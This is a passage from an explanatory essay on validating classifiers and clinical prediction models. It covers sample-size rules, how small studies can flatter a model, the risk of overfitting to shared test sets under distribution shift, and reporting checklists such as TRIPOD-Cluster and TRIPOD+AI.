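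Medical researchers have long used a similar rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which 79% of published validations of COVID-19 models had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. It adds that larger samples can still give imprecise estimates. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found that calculating the sample size by simulation was more reliable than using such rules.

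Small studies can also make a model look better than it is. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* criticises the practice of calling a model validated if the confidence interval in a new study includes the original AUROC. Smaller studies have wider intervals, so collecting less data can make this test easier to pass.

Collecting and labelling data is usually the main expense in testing a finished classifier, since running it takes little computing. Testing a training method takes more. Stacey and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of processor time to train their 2,000 probes, and they offer a lighter version of their tests with three test sets and two kinds of shift. A developer can also save money by testing first on the shift that seems most likely to cause failure. If the classifier misses its pass mark there, the robustness claim is false and the developer can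 postpone the remaining tests.

### Reusing the same test sets

If researchers all use the same test sets, as Stacey and colleagues recommend, they can compare their results directly. However, developers may gradually tune their classifiers to the shared sets. ImageNet offers some reassurance, since its test photographs still ranked classifiers correctly after almost a decade of use.

A collection with five kinds of shift may be easier to overfit than one with thousands of photographs. If developers know that the tests include fog and blur, they can add fog and blur to the training images. Their scores will rise, but the classifiers may be no better at handling a shift the tests leave out, such as mesh. A developer could use the shared test sets to compare methods and keep at least one new source of data hidden until the final test. Anyone who changes the classifier after seeing the result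 would need another hidden source.

### Published guidance

TRIPOD-Cluster, a 19-item checklist by Debray and colleagues, covers much of the reporting described here. It is for medical studies whose data come from several clusters, such as hospitals or countries. Researchers using it should describe how definitions and measurements differ from those in the development data, compare the patients, report performance overall and in each cluster, and state how much it varies. Debray and colleagues also object to the word "validation" because it suggests that a model simply passes or fails.

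*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides updated reporting guidance for clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Such guidelines make studies easier to judge, but a study can report everything properly and still have tested its model at only one hospital. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to carry out a test, from establishing a good dataset to judging whether the model is clinically useful.

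Stacey and colleagues give more guidance on which tests to run for probes. They recommend testing on both mild and severe shifts and on both short and long answers, using strong baselines, and reporting more negative results. They do not recommend reporting a prediction interval or running tests that change one factor at a time. They acknowledge that their own shifts mix several factors, since a new task usually brings a new subject, a different answer length and a different level of difficulty. TRIPOD-Cluster does not require crossed designs either. It covers how to describe the clusters researchers already have, which in medicine are often the hospitals that were willing to share their records.
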